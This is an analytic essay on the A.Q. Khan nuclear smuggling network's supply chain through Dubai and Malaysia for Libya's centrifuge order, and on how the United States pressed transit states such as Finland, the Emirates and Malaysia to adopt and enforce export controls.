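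An intermediary also offered Iraq a bomb design in 1990, along with supplies from Europe through a company Khan owned in Dubai. The Iraqis suspected a trap and asked for a sample, but the Gulf War began three months later. North Korea received about two dozen centrifuges around 2000, according to Daniel Salisbury's *AQ Khan Redux* (RUSI, 2023). North Korea long denied having a centrifuge programme, but in 2010 it showed a visiting American scientist a plant with about 2,000 machines.

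### The Libyan order

Libya was a much bigger customer. It told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that it decided in 1995 to seek Khan's help, but the agency later found that contact had begun about a decade earlier, according to the Arms Control Association's *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History*. In 1997 Libya bought 20 assembled P1 centrifuges, then parts for 200 more. Albright and Hinderstein (2006) recount in *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts* that it then ordered 10,000 P2s. Each P2 has roughly 100 different components, so the order came to about a million parts. The finished plant could have enriched enough uranium for about ten bombs a year.

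Libya also ordered a machine shop, code-named Workshop 1001, to make more centrifuges and replace broken ones. It received drawings of a Chinese nuclear warhead as well. The CIA believed Khan was charging $100 million. George Tenet, the agency's director, recalled that this figure surprised the Libyans, who thought the price was $200 million.

Khan could not fill such an order from Pakistan's cast-offs. In March 2001 General Pervez Musharraf, Pakistan's ruler, also removed him from the laboratory he had run since the 1970s. The network therefore hired workshops abroad, choosing each one to make the parts its machines were suited to.

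| Place | Contribution to the Libyan order |
|---|---|
| Pakistan | Two sample P2 centrifuges |
| Singapore | 300 tonnes of aluminium tubes and bars, from a German company's subsidiary |
| Malaysia | Stationary aluminium parts, about 15 per cent of all the components |
| Turkey | Motors, power supplies and ring magnets, with some parts from Europe |
| South Africa | Equipment for feeding uranium gas into the centrifuges and drawing it out |
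| Spain and Italy | Machine tools and furnaces for Workshop 1001 |
| Dubai | Payments, repacking and onward shipping |

Splitting up the work helped the network get around export controls. Controls often missed a centrifuge's simpler components, as the Swiss dispute over valves had shown, so a supplier could sell them legally, often without knowing their purpose. Where controls did apply, the network gave false end users, chose items just below the control list's specifications, or kept quantities under the licensing threshold. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group also inspected dual-use shipments to one another less strictly, because they assumed that the receiving country had good controls of its own.

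The arrangement was also seriously vulnerable to the failure of almost any one workshop, because a centrifuge won't work if an essential part is missing. The South African company Tradefin tried to make the maraging steel rotors and failed.

### Dubai

Tahir took over his family's trading company, SMB, when his father died in 1985. He got to know Khan by winning contracts to sell air conditioners to Khan's laboratory. Khan came to treat him like a son and paid for his wedding, the only occasion when most of the network's members were in one place. By then SMB dealt in computers, which gave Tahir an ordinary reason to ship goods and move money across borders. In a February 2004 speech, reprinted in Outlook India's *'Proliferation Cannot Be Tolerated'*, President George W. Bush called him the network's "chief financial officer and money launderer" as well as its shipping agent.

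In the basic method, a workshop sent its parts to a trading company in Dubai under a false end-user certificate. Tahir's people repacked them there and issued new papers for the voyage to Libya. American officials cited in a press digest by OODA Loop said that one cargo of centrifuge parts from Malaysia left Dubai labelled "used machinery". The manufacturer's records ended in Dubai and the shipping line's began there, so an investigator would have had to find both sets and notice that they described the same goods.

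The use of several company names made this harder. A delivery note from the Malaysian factory, dated 1 August 2002, was addressed to Gulf Technical Industries, a Dubai company that the British businessman Peter Griffin had reportedly once owned. The goods went instead to another Dubai firm, Desert Electrical Equipment Factory. The police counted four shipments between December 2002 and August 2003, all to a third firm, Aryash Trading Company. The delivery note predates the first of these, so either its date is wrong or the factory sent at least one consignment that the police did not count.

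Dubai's free trade zones also helped smugglers. Traders there can store, repack and re-export goods without formally importing them. They pay no duty, so customs officers have little financial reason to check the goods. In *Nukes ‘R’ Us* (The New York Times, 2004), Gary Milhollin and Kelly Motz of the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control counted 264 firms from Iran and 44 from countries such as Syria and North Korea in their survey of companies around the Jebel Ali zone. Dubai's customs agency advertised that traders could send goods through "without any hassles".

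Other smugglers had used Dubai long before the Libyan order. In 1982 the German dealer Alfred Hempel sent 70 tons of Chinese heavy water there. Someone changed the shipping labels, and 60 tons then went to India and 10 to Argentina.

Milhollin and Motz argued that Washington knew about the problem but did little to press Dubai because the Emirates hosted American troops and bought American weapons. In 2003 Washington did protest about 66 American electrical switches that could detonate a nuclear weapon, but Emirati customs officials let them go to a businessman in Pakistan. A few months later, Lockheed Martin was still preparing to deliver 80 F-16 fighters to the Emirates. Milhollin and Motz were campaigning for tougher policy, but the switches are good evidence for their case because Washington had made a specific request about a specific cargo.

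### The factory in Shah Alam

In 2001 Tahir planned to make centrifuge parts in Turkey with an engineer he knew there, but he changed his mind and took a proposal to the Scomi Group, a Malaysian company that served the oil and gas industry. Its subsidiary Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE) set up a factory in Shah Alam, near Kuala Lumpur, with a permanent staff of about 30. Tahir told the company that the parts were for the oil and gas business in Dubai.

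The police valued the order at about 13 million ringgit. This agrees with the $3.4 million that Taipei Times (2004) reported, since a dollar was then worth 3.8 ringgit. Breivik and Toft, who give a figure of $13 million, seem to have confused the two currencies. SCOPE was therefore due to receive about 3 per cent of the price Khan was thought to be charging Libya, for about 15 per cent of the parts. It was doing fairly simple work on parts that did not rotate.

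The aluminium came from the Singapore subsidiary of the German company Bikar Metal. Much of it arrived as "preforms", partly machined tubes and rods ready for final cutting, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *A Selection of Internal Bikar Metal Asia Invoices, Delivery Notices, and Facsimiles* (2010). The Malaysian police said these materials were not on any control list.

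Urs Tinner, a Swiss engineer whose father had worked with Khan since the 1980s, joined SCOPE as a consultant in April 2002 on Tahir's recommendation. He imported computer-controlled lathes and other machines from Britain and France and supervised production. Whenever the workers finished a component, he took back the drawing, and he deleted the copies on the factory's computers. He said he was protecting trade secrets, and the staff believed him. In October 2003 he left, taking the hard disk from his computer and his personnel file.

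That month, American and British intelligence had five containers taken off the *BBC China*, a German-owned ship on its way from Dubai to Libya. The police inventory lists 25,442 pieces of nine types, in wooden boxes that still carried SCOPE's logo. The pieces included 2,208 casings, enough for more than a fifth of the Libyan order if each centrifuge needed one.

The seizure did not immediately stop the trade. Tahir told the police that two weeks later he sent Libya electrical cabinets and voltage regulators from a Turkish supplier, again through Dubai, and that they arrived without trouble.

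### The Malaysian police report

CIA and MI6 officers took their evidence to the head of Malaysia's Special Branch on 10 November 2003. The police published their findings on 20 February 2004. They concluded that SCOPE's managers had not known what they were making and that the company had broken no law.

The police investigation was politically awkward because Kamaluddin Abdullah, the son of Prime Minister Abdullah Badawi, was the largest shareholder in Scomi. The prime minister told the police to act "without fear or favour", but he also described the parts as "generic" before the investigation was over, according to Dawn's *Malaysia to investigate N-related supply*. When Tenet called SCOPE one of the network's largest plants, an unnamed Malaysian official dismissed him as "discredited" over Iraq. American officials reportedly doubted that the company was as innocent as the police said,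 though they accepted an assurance that it had stopped making the parts.

Still, there is fairly good evidence that SCOPE's owners did not know what the parts were for. Tinner would have had less reason to hide the drawings from people who already knew. Malaysia's nuclear experts, after seeing photographs of the seized parts, said they "could easily be fitted into many industrial or home components". Albright and Hinderstein, who had no reason to protect the prime minister's family, also thought the owners seemed unaware. The police stressed that the parts could not make a complete centrifuge, but this is weaker evidence because the network had divided the work so that no single factory would make one.

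The police were right about Malaysian law. The Atomic Energy Licensing Act did not control such parts, and Malaysia had not yet signed the Additional Protocol, under which governments report exports of specialised nuclear equipment to the IAEA. But the police were wrong that the Non-Proliferation Treaty covered only nuclear materials. Article III also bars members from supplying equipment specially designed for enrichment unless inspectors can monitor the uranium involved. The treaty binds governments, however, and Malaysia had not passed a law applying this duty to companies.

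Similar conduct was a crime in some of the other countries. German law punished false end-user documents. South African law allowed up to 15 years in prison for making centrifuge equipment, which Tradefin was accused of doing. In Japan, four executives of the instrument maker Mitutoyo pleaded guilty in December 2006 to illegally exporting equipment to Malaysia. In Dubai, forwarding uncontrolled goods under a new label was at most a customs offence, because the Emirates did not pass a general export control law until 2007. The network could therefore hide the buyer's identity, and do other incriminating work, where the legal risk was lowest.

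### Why Dubai and Malaysia?

The usual explanation for why smugglers choose a country is that its export controls are weak. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit in Washington, writes that Malaysia was an "ideal choice" for Iranian buyers because it largely lacked controls on transshipment. Salisbury (2018) argues in *Exploring the use of ‘third countries’ in proliferation networks* that a country's level of development and the smugglers' personal connections are often just as important. He bases this on Khan's operation in Malaysia and on Iranian and North Korean dealings there.

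Salisbury also loosely classifies how smugglers use third countries. One use is transshipment, in which goods change ships or wait in a free zone without entering the country's customs territory. Another is re-export, in which goods clear customs on the way in and again on the way out, usually under stricter licensing rules. A third, rarer use is local manufacturing or assembly, for which his examples are SCOPE and the Turkish workshops. He also distinguishes local participants who know the purpose of the goods from those who don't, and considers the network's "footprint", or physical presence, in a country. The network had a large footprint at SCOPE, where hardly anyone knew what the goods were for. It needed less equipment in Dubai but relied on Tahir, who knew nearly everything.

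Many countries had export laws as weak as Malaysia's in 2001, so weak controls alone can't explain why Tahir went there. He had married a Malaysian in 1998 and become a permanent resident. Malaysia also had experienced machinists, and there was a metal dealer in neighbouring Singapore. His first choice, Turkey, had also depended on a personal contact. The network operated in South Africa too, even though the country belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group and had severe penalties. Gerhard Wisser, a German engineer there, had known other members for years.

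Other smuggling cases support the same conclusion, though less clearly. Salisbury cites a survey of 122 cases of Iranian procurement, of which five involved Malaysia, 13 the Emirates and 38 China. Six involved the United States and five Austria, although both had much stricter laws than Malaysia. Countries with strict laws probably detect more of the smuggling on their territory, so the survey probably understates the use of countries with lax laws. But it does show that smugglers also operate in countries with good laws. In 2017 United Nations investigators reported that North Korean intelligence was running an arms business from Malaysia, seven years after Malaysia had passed a modern export control law.

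Salisbury's argument is more persuasive for Malaysia than for Dubai. A factory needs machinists and a manager who trusts the customer, and SCOPE's parts looked so ordinary that a licensing officer might have approved them even under a better law. Relabelling cargo, as the network did in Dubai, takes little skill but depends on customs officers not asking questions. Tahir had family reasons to be in Dubai too, but stricter inspection there would have interfered with almost everything he shipped.

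### The participants in court

Breivik and Toft report that by February 2007 prosecutors in eight countries had charged about 15 people connected with the network. In 2006 Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, said his agency had identified 30 companies in 30 countries.

Khan never faced trial. He confessed on television in February 2004, and Musharraf pardoned him within a day. He spent several years under house arrest and died in 2021. Pakistan questioned other people from his laboratory but prosecuted none, and it would not let foreign investigators interview Khan. Malaysia detained Tahir without publishing charges and later released him. Peter Griffin denied taking part in the network. British and Emirati investigations of him and his son ended without prosecution, and he won damages from a London newspaper that had wrongly reported a conviction.

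The longest early sentence, just over seven years, went to Rainer Vollmerich, a German who had falsified end-user documents to send nuclear goods to Pakistan through South Africa. Henk Slebos, a Dutch friend of Khan's from university, was sentenced to four months in prison and a fine in 2005, and he appealed. A Dutch court had convicted him in 1983 for re-exporting an American oscilloscope to Pakistan through the Emirates. In the 1990s his companies sent Pakistan about one shipment a week, despite repeated warnings from Dutch officials.

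South Africa, Germany and Switzerland prosecuted people over the Libyan order. South Africa dropped its charges against Johan Meyer of Tradefin, who gave evidence against others, and in 2007 Wisser accepted a suspended sentence in a plea bargain. In 2008 a German court sentenced Gotthard Lerch, a German engineer who had worked with Khan for decades, to five and a half years. A Swiss court convicted Urs Tinner, his brother and his father in 2012, but none of them had to go back to prison.

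Prosecutors had trouble because the evidence, like the supply chain, was spread across several countries. Switzerland, Liechtenstein, Malaysia and South Africa left German requests for help in Lerch's case unanswered for a long time. Washington was telling other governments to punish the network, but it did not give Swiss investigators the information they requested about the Tinners, which could have helped them do so. The Tinners had been informants for the CIA, which wanted to protect its sources.

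### Could Libya have built its own centrifuges?

Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a former State Department adviser, thinks that controls on centrifuge technology are largely no longer useful. Kemp (2014) argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* that nearly any state can make the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or materials that export controls could block. He draws on the history of centrifuge development in 20 countries and on once-secret American and British studies. He also interviewed technical directors of programmes in nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran, according to MIT News' *3 Questions*. On this view, closing the route through Dubai would only push a determined government to make simpler machines at home. Kemp would rather address the reasons governments want a bomb, such as fear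 of their neighbours or a desire for status.

The difference in performance between the two Pakistani centrifuge models gives his argument some support. By Albright and Hinderstein's figures, a country would need about 2,000 P1s or about 1,000 P2s to make enough uranium for one bomb a year. A government that could not buy maraging steel would need roughly twice as many aluminium machines, which would be inconvenient but not prohibitive.

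Libya is harder to fit into his argument. It had worked on centrifuges with a German expert in the 1980s, but the effort slowed when he left and did not recover until after 1995, according to NTI's *Libya Nuclear Overview*. Buying parts did not solve the problem quickly either. When Libya gave up its weapons programme in December 2003, it had many P2 components but could not assemble a complete P2 from them, because it had none of the steel rotor tubes or bellows it had ordered. One of its two sample P2s lacked its anti-corrosion coating, and much of the equipment was still in packing crates.

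Kemp acknowledges that Libya is an exception and blames its institutions, since a government has to know how to run a research programme. He also accepts that technology controls can make this weakness worse. This concession matters because a state with poor engineers and managers is the kind that would pay $100 million for a finished plant. Albright and Hinderstein estimated that Libya could have had its plant assembled within about four or five years if nobody had exposed the network. Their estimate may be optimistic, given how little Libya had done with what it received, but Khan had promised to help it assemble and run the machines.

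Other evidence also makes it hard to accept all of Kemp's argument. His historical cases include industrial countries such as Italy and Sweden, which are a poor guide to what Libya could do. Former programme directors may also exaggerate their independence. Khan used to insist that Pakistan's centrifuges were entirely its own work, but in a 1999 interview cited by exportcontrols.info, he said that the programme depended mainly on purchases. Albright and Hinderstein doubt that Iran would have learned to enrich uranium without the network, whose drawings let Iran skip many difficult research steps. Iran has since developed at least ten models of centrifuge, so cutting off its suppliers would have made far more difference in 1987 than it did in 2003.

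## Getting transit states to pass and use their own laws

If an American customs officer suspects that a crate in a Dubai free zone holds centrifuge parts, only Emirati officers can search it, and only an Emirati court can imprison the trader who relabelled it there. The United States can later fine the manufacturer or cut the trader off from American goods, but by then the crate has usually reached the target state.

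The local officers also need a law to enforce, which Malaysia lacked when the Khan network had centrifuge parts made there. A usable law lists the controlled goods and requires a licence to export, re-export or tranship them. It lets customs hold a suspicious cargo while someone checks the papers, and punishes false declarations. Ports compete on speed, so a government that adopts such rules may lose trade to a neighbour that doesn't. The United States has twice made a sustained effort to change those incentives, first with Europe's neutral countries and a few Asian states in the 1980s, and again after the exposure of Khan's network.

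### Datasaab and the VAX computers

In 1975 the Swedish company Stansaab agreed to supply the Soviet Union with air traffic control equipment, including a system for Moscow, for about 320 million kronor. The deal depended on an American licence, which still had not come two years later. By then finished equipment was filling the storerooms, and the Soviets needed the system running in time for the 1980 Olympics.

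The Foreign Broadcast Information Service's *West Europe Report* (1981) includes a translated investigation by a Swedish business magazine into what the company did next. In July 1977 the company's chief executive applied for a narrower licence that left out the parts the Americans considered most sensitive. These included extractors, which pick aircraft out of raw radar signals. Without them, controllers could not guide planes that lacked equipment for identifying themselves, so the licence would cover a system that was useless under Soviet conditions. At a board meeting in September he suggested shipping the completed equipment anyway and calling it a loan until a licence arrived. The directors neither adopted nor firmly rejected this plan. They drafted a letter asking the industry minister what to do but never sent it.

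The Americans granted the limited licence that October, and the company, which soon merged into Datasaab, began deliveries that went beyond it. The Swedish state was a part-owner, and its industry ministry had guaranteed that it would report the deliveries to Washington but did not. None of this broke Swedish law. The Americans fined the company about $3.1 million in 1984, long after Moscow had received the equipment.

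The other well-known case involved VAX minicomputers, made by the Digital Equipment Corporation of Massachusetts. Time reported that Richard Mueller, a West German dealer, had been getting electronics for the Soviet Union for more than a decade. The US government put him on a list of forbidden customers in 1981. Over the next two years he still bought two VAXes from Digital's West German subsidiary, through a firm he controlled, and both went missing.

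Another consignment of VAXes went to South Africa and was then shipped north towards Sweden. West German customs officers seized part of it from a ship in Hamburg in November 1983 (Burks, *Moscow-Bound Computer Is Seized*, 1983). More of the equipment had reached Sweden, which refused to let it continue to the Soviet Union (The New York Times, *Sweden Bars Computers On Way to Soviet*, December 1983). The Pentagon ended up with the machines seized in West Germany and swapped them with the Air Force for an IBM computer to track export licences. A notice in the new computer centre dedicated it to the KGB for funding the project, according to Tech Monitor.

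Swedish customs could stop boxes of computers once someone told them what to look for. Datasaab was a harder problem because its equipment left the country openly, and no Swedish law had stopped the company, which the state partly owned, from ignoring the terms of an American licence. Western technology also leaked through countries that were not neutral. American intelligence identified more than 30,000 pieces of Western equipment and over 400,000 documents that Soviet agents had acquired in the five years to 1982. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that most of this came through Western Europe and Japan, regions that included CoCom members as well as neutrals.

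### Section 5(k)

American officials distrusted neutral countries before either case. In 1976 a Pentagon task force led by J. Fred Bucy, a Texas Instruments executive, argued that the United States should sell neutrals only what it would also sell the Soviet Union (Jensen-Eriksen 2019, *The Northern Front in the Technological Cold War*). President Carter's officials did little with the task force's report, but President Reagan's read it carefully. In 1984 the Americans warned Austria that it would have only "pastries and 1950s machinery" left if it did not tighten its controls on re-exports. A Swedish civil defence agency feared that an American embargo would return Sweden to the age of the horse and carriage.

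In January 1985, the National Academies reported, Reagan told the Defense Department to review licence applications for certain goods going to 15 non-communist destinations where it thought diversion especially likely. These included Austria, Finland, Sweden and Switzerland, and the extra review delayed licensing. That year Congress also added an incentive through section 5(k) of the Export Administration Act, under which a country outside CoCom could receive the same licensing treatment as a member if it adopted comparable controls. Officials and businesspeople called this "Gold Card" status.

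CoCom set out five things that a country had to do:

1. issue reliable import certificates and confirm that goods had arrived;
2. control re-exports of goods from CoCom members;
3. control exports of similar goods made at home;
4. cooperate in checks on buyers before and after shipment;
5. cooperate in enforcement, including in free-trade zones and on transhipments.

The third was the most awkward for a neutral government, because banning sales of its own products to Moscow looked like joining one side of the Cold War. The government could present the second as respect for a supplier's conditions.

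The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) lists nine licensing benefits, which Washington granted a few at a time as a country made progress. One was an answer to licence applications within 15 days, or 30 if officials asked for an extension. Others let companies buy controlled goods without individual licences, or re-export them without asking Washington again. No country could have received more than eight benefits by December 1990, because the ninth, for licence-free trade within CoCom, was not yet in force.

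| Country | First benefit | Benefits by December 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | June 1986 | 8 |
| Sweden | July 1987 | 3 |
| Finland | August 1987 | 8 |
| Singapore | October 1987 | 2 |
| Austria | December 1987 | 4 |

Switzerland already had long practice, having quietly limited its strategic trade with the Soviet bloc under a 1951 understanding with Washington. Sweden guaranteed that its companies would not re-export classified American technology, and its defence procurement agency checked their compliance, officially on a voluntary basis. The Americans then accepted only Swedish licence applications that the agency had already approved. Austria also relied on voluntary agreements, in which companies certified to their own government that they would follow the supplier's re-export conditions. Singapore's two benefits covered less sensitive goods and purchases by its government agencies,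 which suggests its cooperation was fairly limited. South Korea signed an agreement in 1987, but its parliament ratified it only in 1989, and its first benefits were not due until late 1990.

The National Academies thought that only two of the benefits, broader licences and the freedom to re-export, had significant value, and Sweden and Singapore had received neither. They also found no real penalty for refusing to cooperate, because other CoCom members rarely restricted trade with non-communist countries. Several members were reluctant to negotiate with outsiders because they disliked the extraterritorial aspect of the demands. The United States was therefore mostly offering to ease its own restrictions. That could still be a strong incentive, as Finland discovered when Washington stopped processing its applications.

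### Finland

Finland shared a long border with the Soviet Union and sold it a lot of technology. Its government could already stop unwanted exports quietly, because annual quotas governed trade with Moscow, each sale needed official permission, and the central bank handled the payments. Even so, the Finnish security police warned in 1979 that substantial amounts of embargoed Western technology were passing through the country to the east.

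The Finnish foreign ministry tried to stay out of any promises companies made to Washington not to re-export American goods, which it regarded as the companies' own business. In March 1984 the Finnish army wanted to buy American night sights for anti-tank missiles, and Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, linked the sale to Finland's re-exports. He wanted Finland to copy the Swedish system. Finland tightened its customs rules on goods in transit and added military electronics to its arms export list, but was unwilling to do more.

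A much more serious dispute followed over two small submersibles. The Soviet Academy of Sciences wanted research craft that could dive to six kilometres, and the Finnish company Rauma-Repola thought it could build them from steel, which was cheaper than the usual titanium. The company told the CIA about the project from the start and later counted roughly a dozen meetings with the agency. The Americans asked many questions but raised no objection, apparently because they doubted steel would survive the pressure. Rauma-Repola signed the contract in May 1985.

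In February 1986 Washington realised that the craft might work and demanded that Rauma-Repola cancel its contract. American experts said the Soviet navy could use them to cut underwater cables or remove the sensors that tracked its submarines. The company refused. The American ambassador then told President Mauno Koivisto that the United States had frozen all licence applications for goods going to Finland until the matter was settled. In reply to a letter from Vice-President George H. W. Bush, Koivisto said he would prevent re-exports of embargoed Western goods but had no legal power to forbid a private company from selling Finnish technology.

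Finland and the United States reached a compromise in June 1987. Rauma-Repola could deliver the two submersibles late and with reduced performance, but it would accept no further orders. Finland promised in an exchange of letters to control re-exports. For goods of Finnish origin it promised only "information and consultations", in keeping with its claim that it could not ban their export. A private body, the Confederation of Finnish Industries, handled the most delicate work. Its staff screened export applications for CoCom-controlled technology and warned the American embassy about planned sales. Finland received its first 5(k) benefits about two months after the compromise.

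Jensen-Eriksen considers this an American success but doesn't attribute it to pressure alone. Finnish industry wanted closer ties with Western Europe, and the Soviet Union was an increasingly backward partner. Finland had refused earlier proposals from Denmark and West Germany for formal arrangements and gave way only after the freeze, which strongly suggests that American pressure mattered. But a government with less to gain from the West might have held out longer.

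The effect on the flow of technology was probably small. American officials repeatedly told the Finns in private that no substantial leakage had occurred through Finland in the mid-1980s. Perle was partly concerned about other countries, arguing that American and allied companies would resist new restrictions if communist buyers could switch to suppliers outside CoCom. A deal with one neutral country would also put the other neutrals' companies at a disadvantage. This seems to have worked on Sweden, which received its first benefits a month before Finland but complained in 1988 that it had fallen behind.

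Finland's secret arrangement allowed officials to refuse export licences, but judges would not send anyone to prison without a published rule. Prosecutors charged two businessmen with treason for selling computers and other Western equipment to the Soviet Union, and a lower court convicted them. In 1991 the Supreme Court cleared them of treason because Finland had never committed itself to CoCom's rules, though they paid fines for breaking ordinary Finnish export regulations.

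Companies also reduced their need for American licences. Nokia, whose main customer for telephone exchanges was the Soviet Union, tried to limit the number of American components in the equipment it sold there. By 1991 this was common enough that the National Academies included "de-Americanization" in a glossary of export control terms.

### Resolution 1540

The United States had been interested in Asian ports since at least early 1986, when a delegation visited Malaysia and Singapore to ask about their export controls, among other things, according to the National Academies' *Panel Foreign Fact-Finding Mission Reports*. By the end of 1990 Singapore had its two benefits and Malaysia had none. When CoCom closed in 1994, Washington lost the standard it had used to judge other countries' controls.

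After Khan's network was exposed, the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540 on 28 April 2004. It requires every country to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and the means of delivering them, away from terrorists and other private groups. Each state must have effective controls on exports, transit, transhipment and re-exports of related materials, with penalties for breaking them. The resolution is legally binding, so a transit state could no longer dismiss export controls as a private arrangement among rich exporters.

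That complaint had been common. Blackford (2005), in *Multilateral Nuclear Export Controls After the A.Q. Khan Network*, noted that developing countries called the Nuclear Suppliers Group discriminatory because its dual-use list went beyond the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Malaysia, which had never joined the group, was one of the two countries whose poor implementation he examined. He thought many states would need help, and others might more readily accept a control list that came from the treaty itself.

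Resolution 1540 leaves each government to decide which goods to control and what counts as effective controls, and it sets no punishment for governments that do little. A committee collects national reports, the first of which were due within six months of the resolution's adoption. Malaysia sent its report in October 2004, but its parliament did not pass a general export control law until 2010.

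The dates of other laws in the region do not follow the resolution closely either. Singapore's Strategic Goods (Control) Act dates from 2003, a year before the resolution, according to Aoi (2016), *Historical Background of Export Control Development in Selected Countries and Regions*. Thailand issued rules on dual-use exports in 2015, and the Philippines passed its law the same year. The resolution gave reformers a legal argument, but some governments took 11 years to comply, so it cannot explain why the Emirates acted in 2007 and Malaysia in 2010.

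### The diversion list and the Emirati law

In February 2007 BIS proposed a category of countries called "destinations of diversion concern". Exports to them would need more licences and face closer scrutiny. To choose the countries, BIS would consider how much cargo passed through each one, how good its export controls were, and whether its government helped to stop suspicious shipments. The proposal named no country, but most observers assumed it was aimed at the United Arab Emirates. In June 2006 BIS had restricted exports to Mayrow General Trading, a Dubai company it connected to electronic parts for roadside bombs in Iraq.

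The threat resembled the slow licensing of the 1980s, but it covered a whole national market. The Emirates were by then the largest Arab buyer of American goods, and much of Dubai's business was reselling imports. Traders in Singapore or Hong Kong could take that business if American suppliers began to treat every order from Dubai as suspect. But American exporters would also have lost sales, and the US Navy depended on Dubai's port at Jebel Ali.

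The Emirates passed their first general export control law on 31 August 2007, about six months after the proposal. It let the government restrict exports, re-exports and goods in transit for security and foreign policy reasons. BIS never put the diversion list into force.

The sequence suggests that American pressure is the most likely explanation for when the law was passed, but it is less certain that pressure was why it was passed. The Security Council had banned the supply of many nuclear and missile goods to Iran in December 2006, so the Emirates had new international duties on top of the older one under Resolution 1540. Abu Dhabi, the richest emirate and the seat of the federal government, also feared Iran more than Dubai did and earned less from Iranian trade, and a federal law gave it a say over Dubai's ports. Emirati leaders also had reason to worry about their reputation in Washington,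 where an uproar in Congress in 2006 had forced the company DP World to give up its American port terminals.

The Emirates also wanted nuclear power. They announced a nuclear energy policy in April 2008 and in 2009 signed an agreement with the United States that would let American companies supply reactor technology. They gave up the right to enrich uranium or reprocess used fuel on their territory, which few buyers had ever done. Some members of Congress still wanted to block the agreement until the Emirates stopped the flow of sensitive goods to Iran. The agreement took effect in December 2009.

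Nuclear cooperation probably influenced how the Emirates used the law more than whether they passed it. The law came first, and for its first two years there was little sign of enforcement. In 2009, while Congress was considering the nuclear agreement, the government set up the committee meant to administer the controls. A country asking for reactors had to show that it could look after nuclear technology, and officials with an office and a budget were better evidence of that than a law alone.

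### The 2010 sanctions act and Malaysia

Congress revived the BIS idea in the Comprehensive Iran Sanctions, Accountability, and Divestment Act, which President Obama signed on 1 July 2010. The act required the director of national intelligence to identify countries through which sensitive goods were reaching Iran. If the president found that a government was allowing substantial diversion, he had to name the country a destination of diversion concern. American companies would then need a licence to export certain goods there, and officials would normally refuse to grant one. The president could delay the licence requirement for a year if the government was improving its controls.

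Obama named no country. As with the Battle Act in the 1950s, an exception for governments that were trying let the United States threaten a friendly country without punishing it. This might have been a sensible use of the threat, since its purpose was to get governments to act. But a government could also qualify for the exception by passing a law and promising to enforce it later.

Malaysia, which had no general export control law, acted before Obama signed the US act. Its lower house passed the Strategic Trade Bill in early April 2010, about a week before Prime Minister Najib Razak met Obama at a nuclear security summit in Washington. The Malaysian law covers exports, transit, transhipment and brokering (arranging deals between other countries). It is one of the world's harshest, with penalties up to death if an illegal export causes someone to die.

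There is good evidence that the United States put pressure on Malaysia over the preceding year. In April 2009 prosecutors in California brought a case against Majid Kakavand, an Iranian whom they accused of buying American electronics through a company in Kuala Lumpur and sending them on to Iran. That year US officials also visited Malaysian banks to warn them that North Korean arms companies had accounts there. Salisbury cites a leaked cable about meetings in November between Robert Einhorn, the State Department's adviser on nonproliferation, and Malaysia's trade ministry, central bank and nuclear licensing board. Other cables named ten Malaysian companies that the United States suspected of buying for Iran, but only seven of them were in Malaysia's company register.

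The Senate had passed its version of the Iran sanctions bill, including the provisions on diversion, in January 2010, so Malaysian officials could expect the list when they finished their own bill. But Najib, who had taken office in April 2009, also wanted better relations with Washington for trade and investment, and his government was considering nuclear power. Malaysia's electronics industry stood to benefit from the law too, because foreign suppliers would be more willing to send advanced equipment to a country with proper controls.

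American pressure explains the timing less clearly in Malaysia than in the Emirates. The scandal over the Khan factory embarrassed the previous prime minister's family in 2004, but Malaysia did not pass a law for another six years. The American complaints of 2009 were more specific, naming companies, banks and people, and the prime minister by then had other things to gain from cooperating. The summit then gave him a deadline. Malaysia would probably have legislated eventually without all this, as Thailand and the Philippines did, but perhaps several years later.

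### Using the laws

The clearest sign of enforcement in the Emirates came in June 2010, when the government closed 40 companies it suspected of supplying Iran with dual-use or dangerous goods. The central bank also froze accounts connected to Iranian organisations. The Security Council had tightened its sanctions on Iran earlier that month, and Congress was about to finish its own sanctions bill, so the Emirates had reason to act quickly.

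Closing a trading company interrupts its shipments, but the owner can register another under a new name. Prosecuting the people involved does more lasting damage to a network. In 2017 an Abu Dhabi court sentenced an Iranian to ten years in prison for trying to send equipment to Iran for its nuclear programme. Few such cases have been made public compared with the number of Emirati companies named in American sanctions announcements.

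Malaysia has also been more willing to close firms and expel suspects than to try them. After UN investigators exposed Glocom, a North Korean military radio business operating from Kuala Lumpur, Malaysian police said in 2017 that the authorities were removing two companies linked to it from the register. In 2021 Malaysia extradited Mun Chol Myong, a North Korean businessman, to face money-laundering charges in the United States. North Korea responded by breaking off diplomatic relations with Malaysia. The extradition showed that Malaysia would accept damage to its diplomatic relations to help Washington, though it left the trial to an American court.

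Licensing can change behaviour more often than prosecution can, because it makes a company describe the goods and the buyer before each controlled shipment. But a rise in the number of licences may mean that officials have persuaded more exporters to obey the law, or only that trade has grown. A better test would be how often officials refuse a licence, inspect a cargo that has none, or find that a declared buyer doesn't exist.

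The Institute for Science and International Security's Peddling Peril Index is meant to measure this difference. It ranks 200 countries and territories on a 1,300-point scale, with up to 200 points for legislation, 100 for international commitments, 400 for enforcement, 400 for the ability to prevent illicit finance and 200 for the ability to monitor trade. A perfect law would therefore earn a government only about 15 per cent of the points. The weights are a matter of judgement. Because the index relies largely on public information, it may also underrate a country that stops shipments quietly, or overrate one with impressive institutions and a great deal of undetected smuggling.

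Smugglers went on using both countries. In 2014 Nicholas Kaiga, a Belgian, pleaded guilty in an American court over a scheme to send Iran, through Malaysia, aluminium tubes of a kind that could have been used in centrifuges. UN investigators reported that officials of North Korea's main arms dealer had travelled to Malaysia between 2012 and 2015. In December 2023 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on companies in Malaysia and elsewhere that it accused of obtaining parts for Iranian drones, and in April 2025 it did the same to Emirati companies it accused of similar purchases. In December 2024 it also accused an Emirati front company of laundering money for North Korea.

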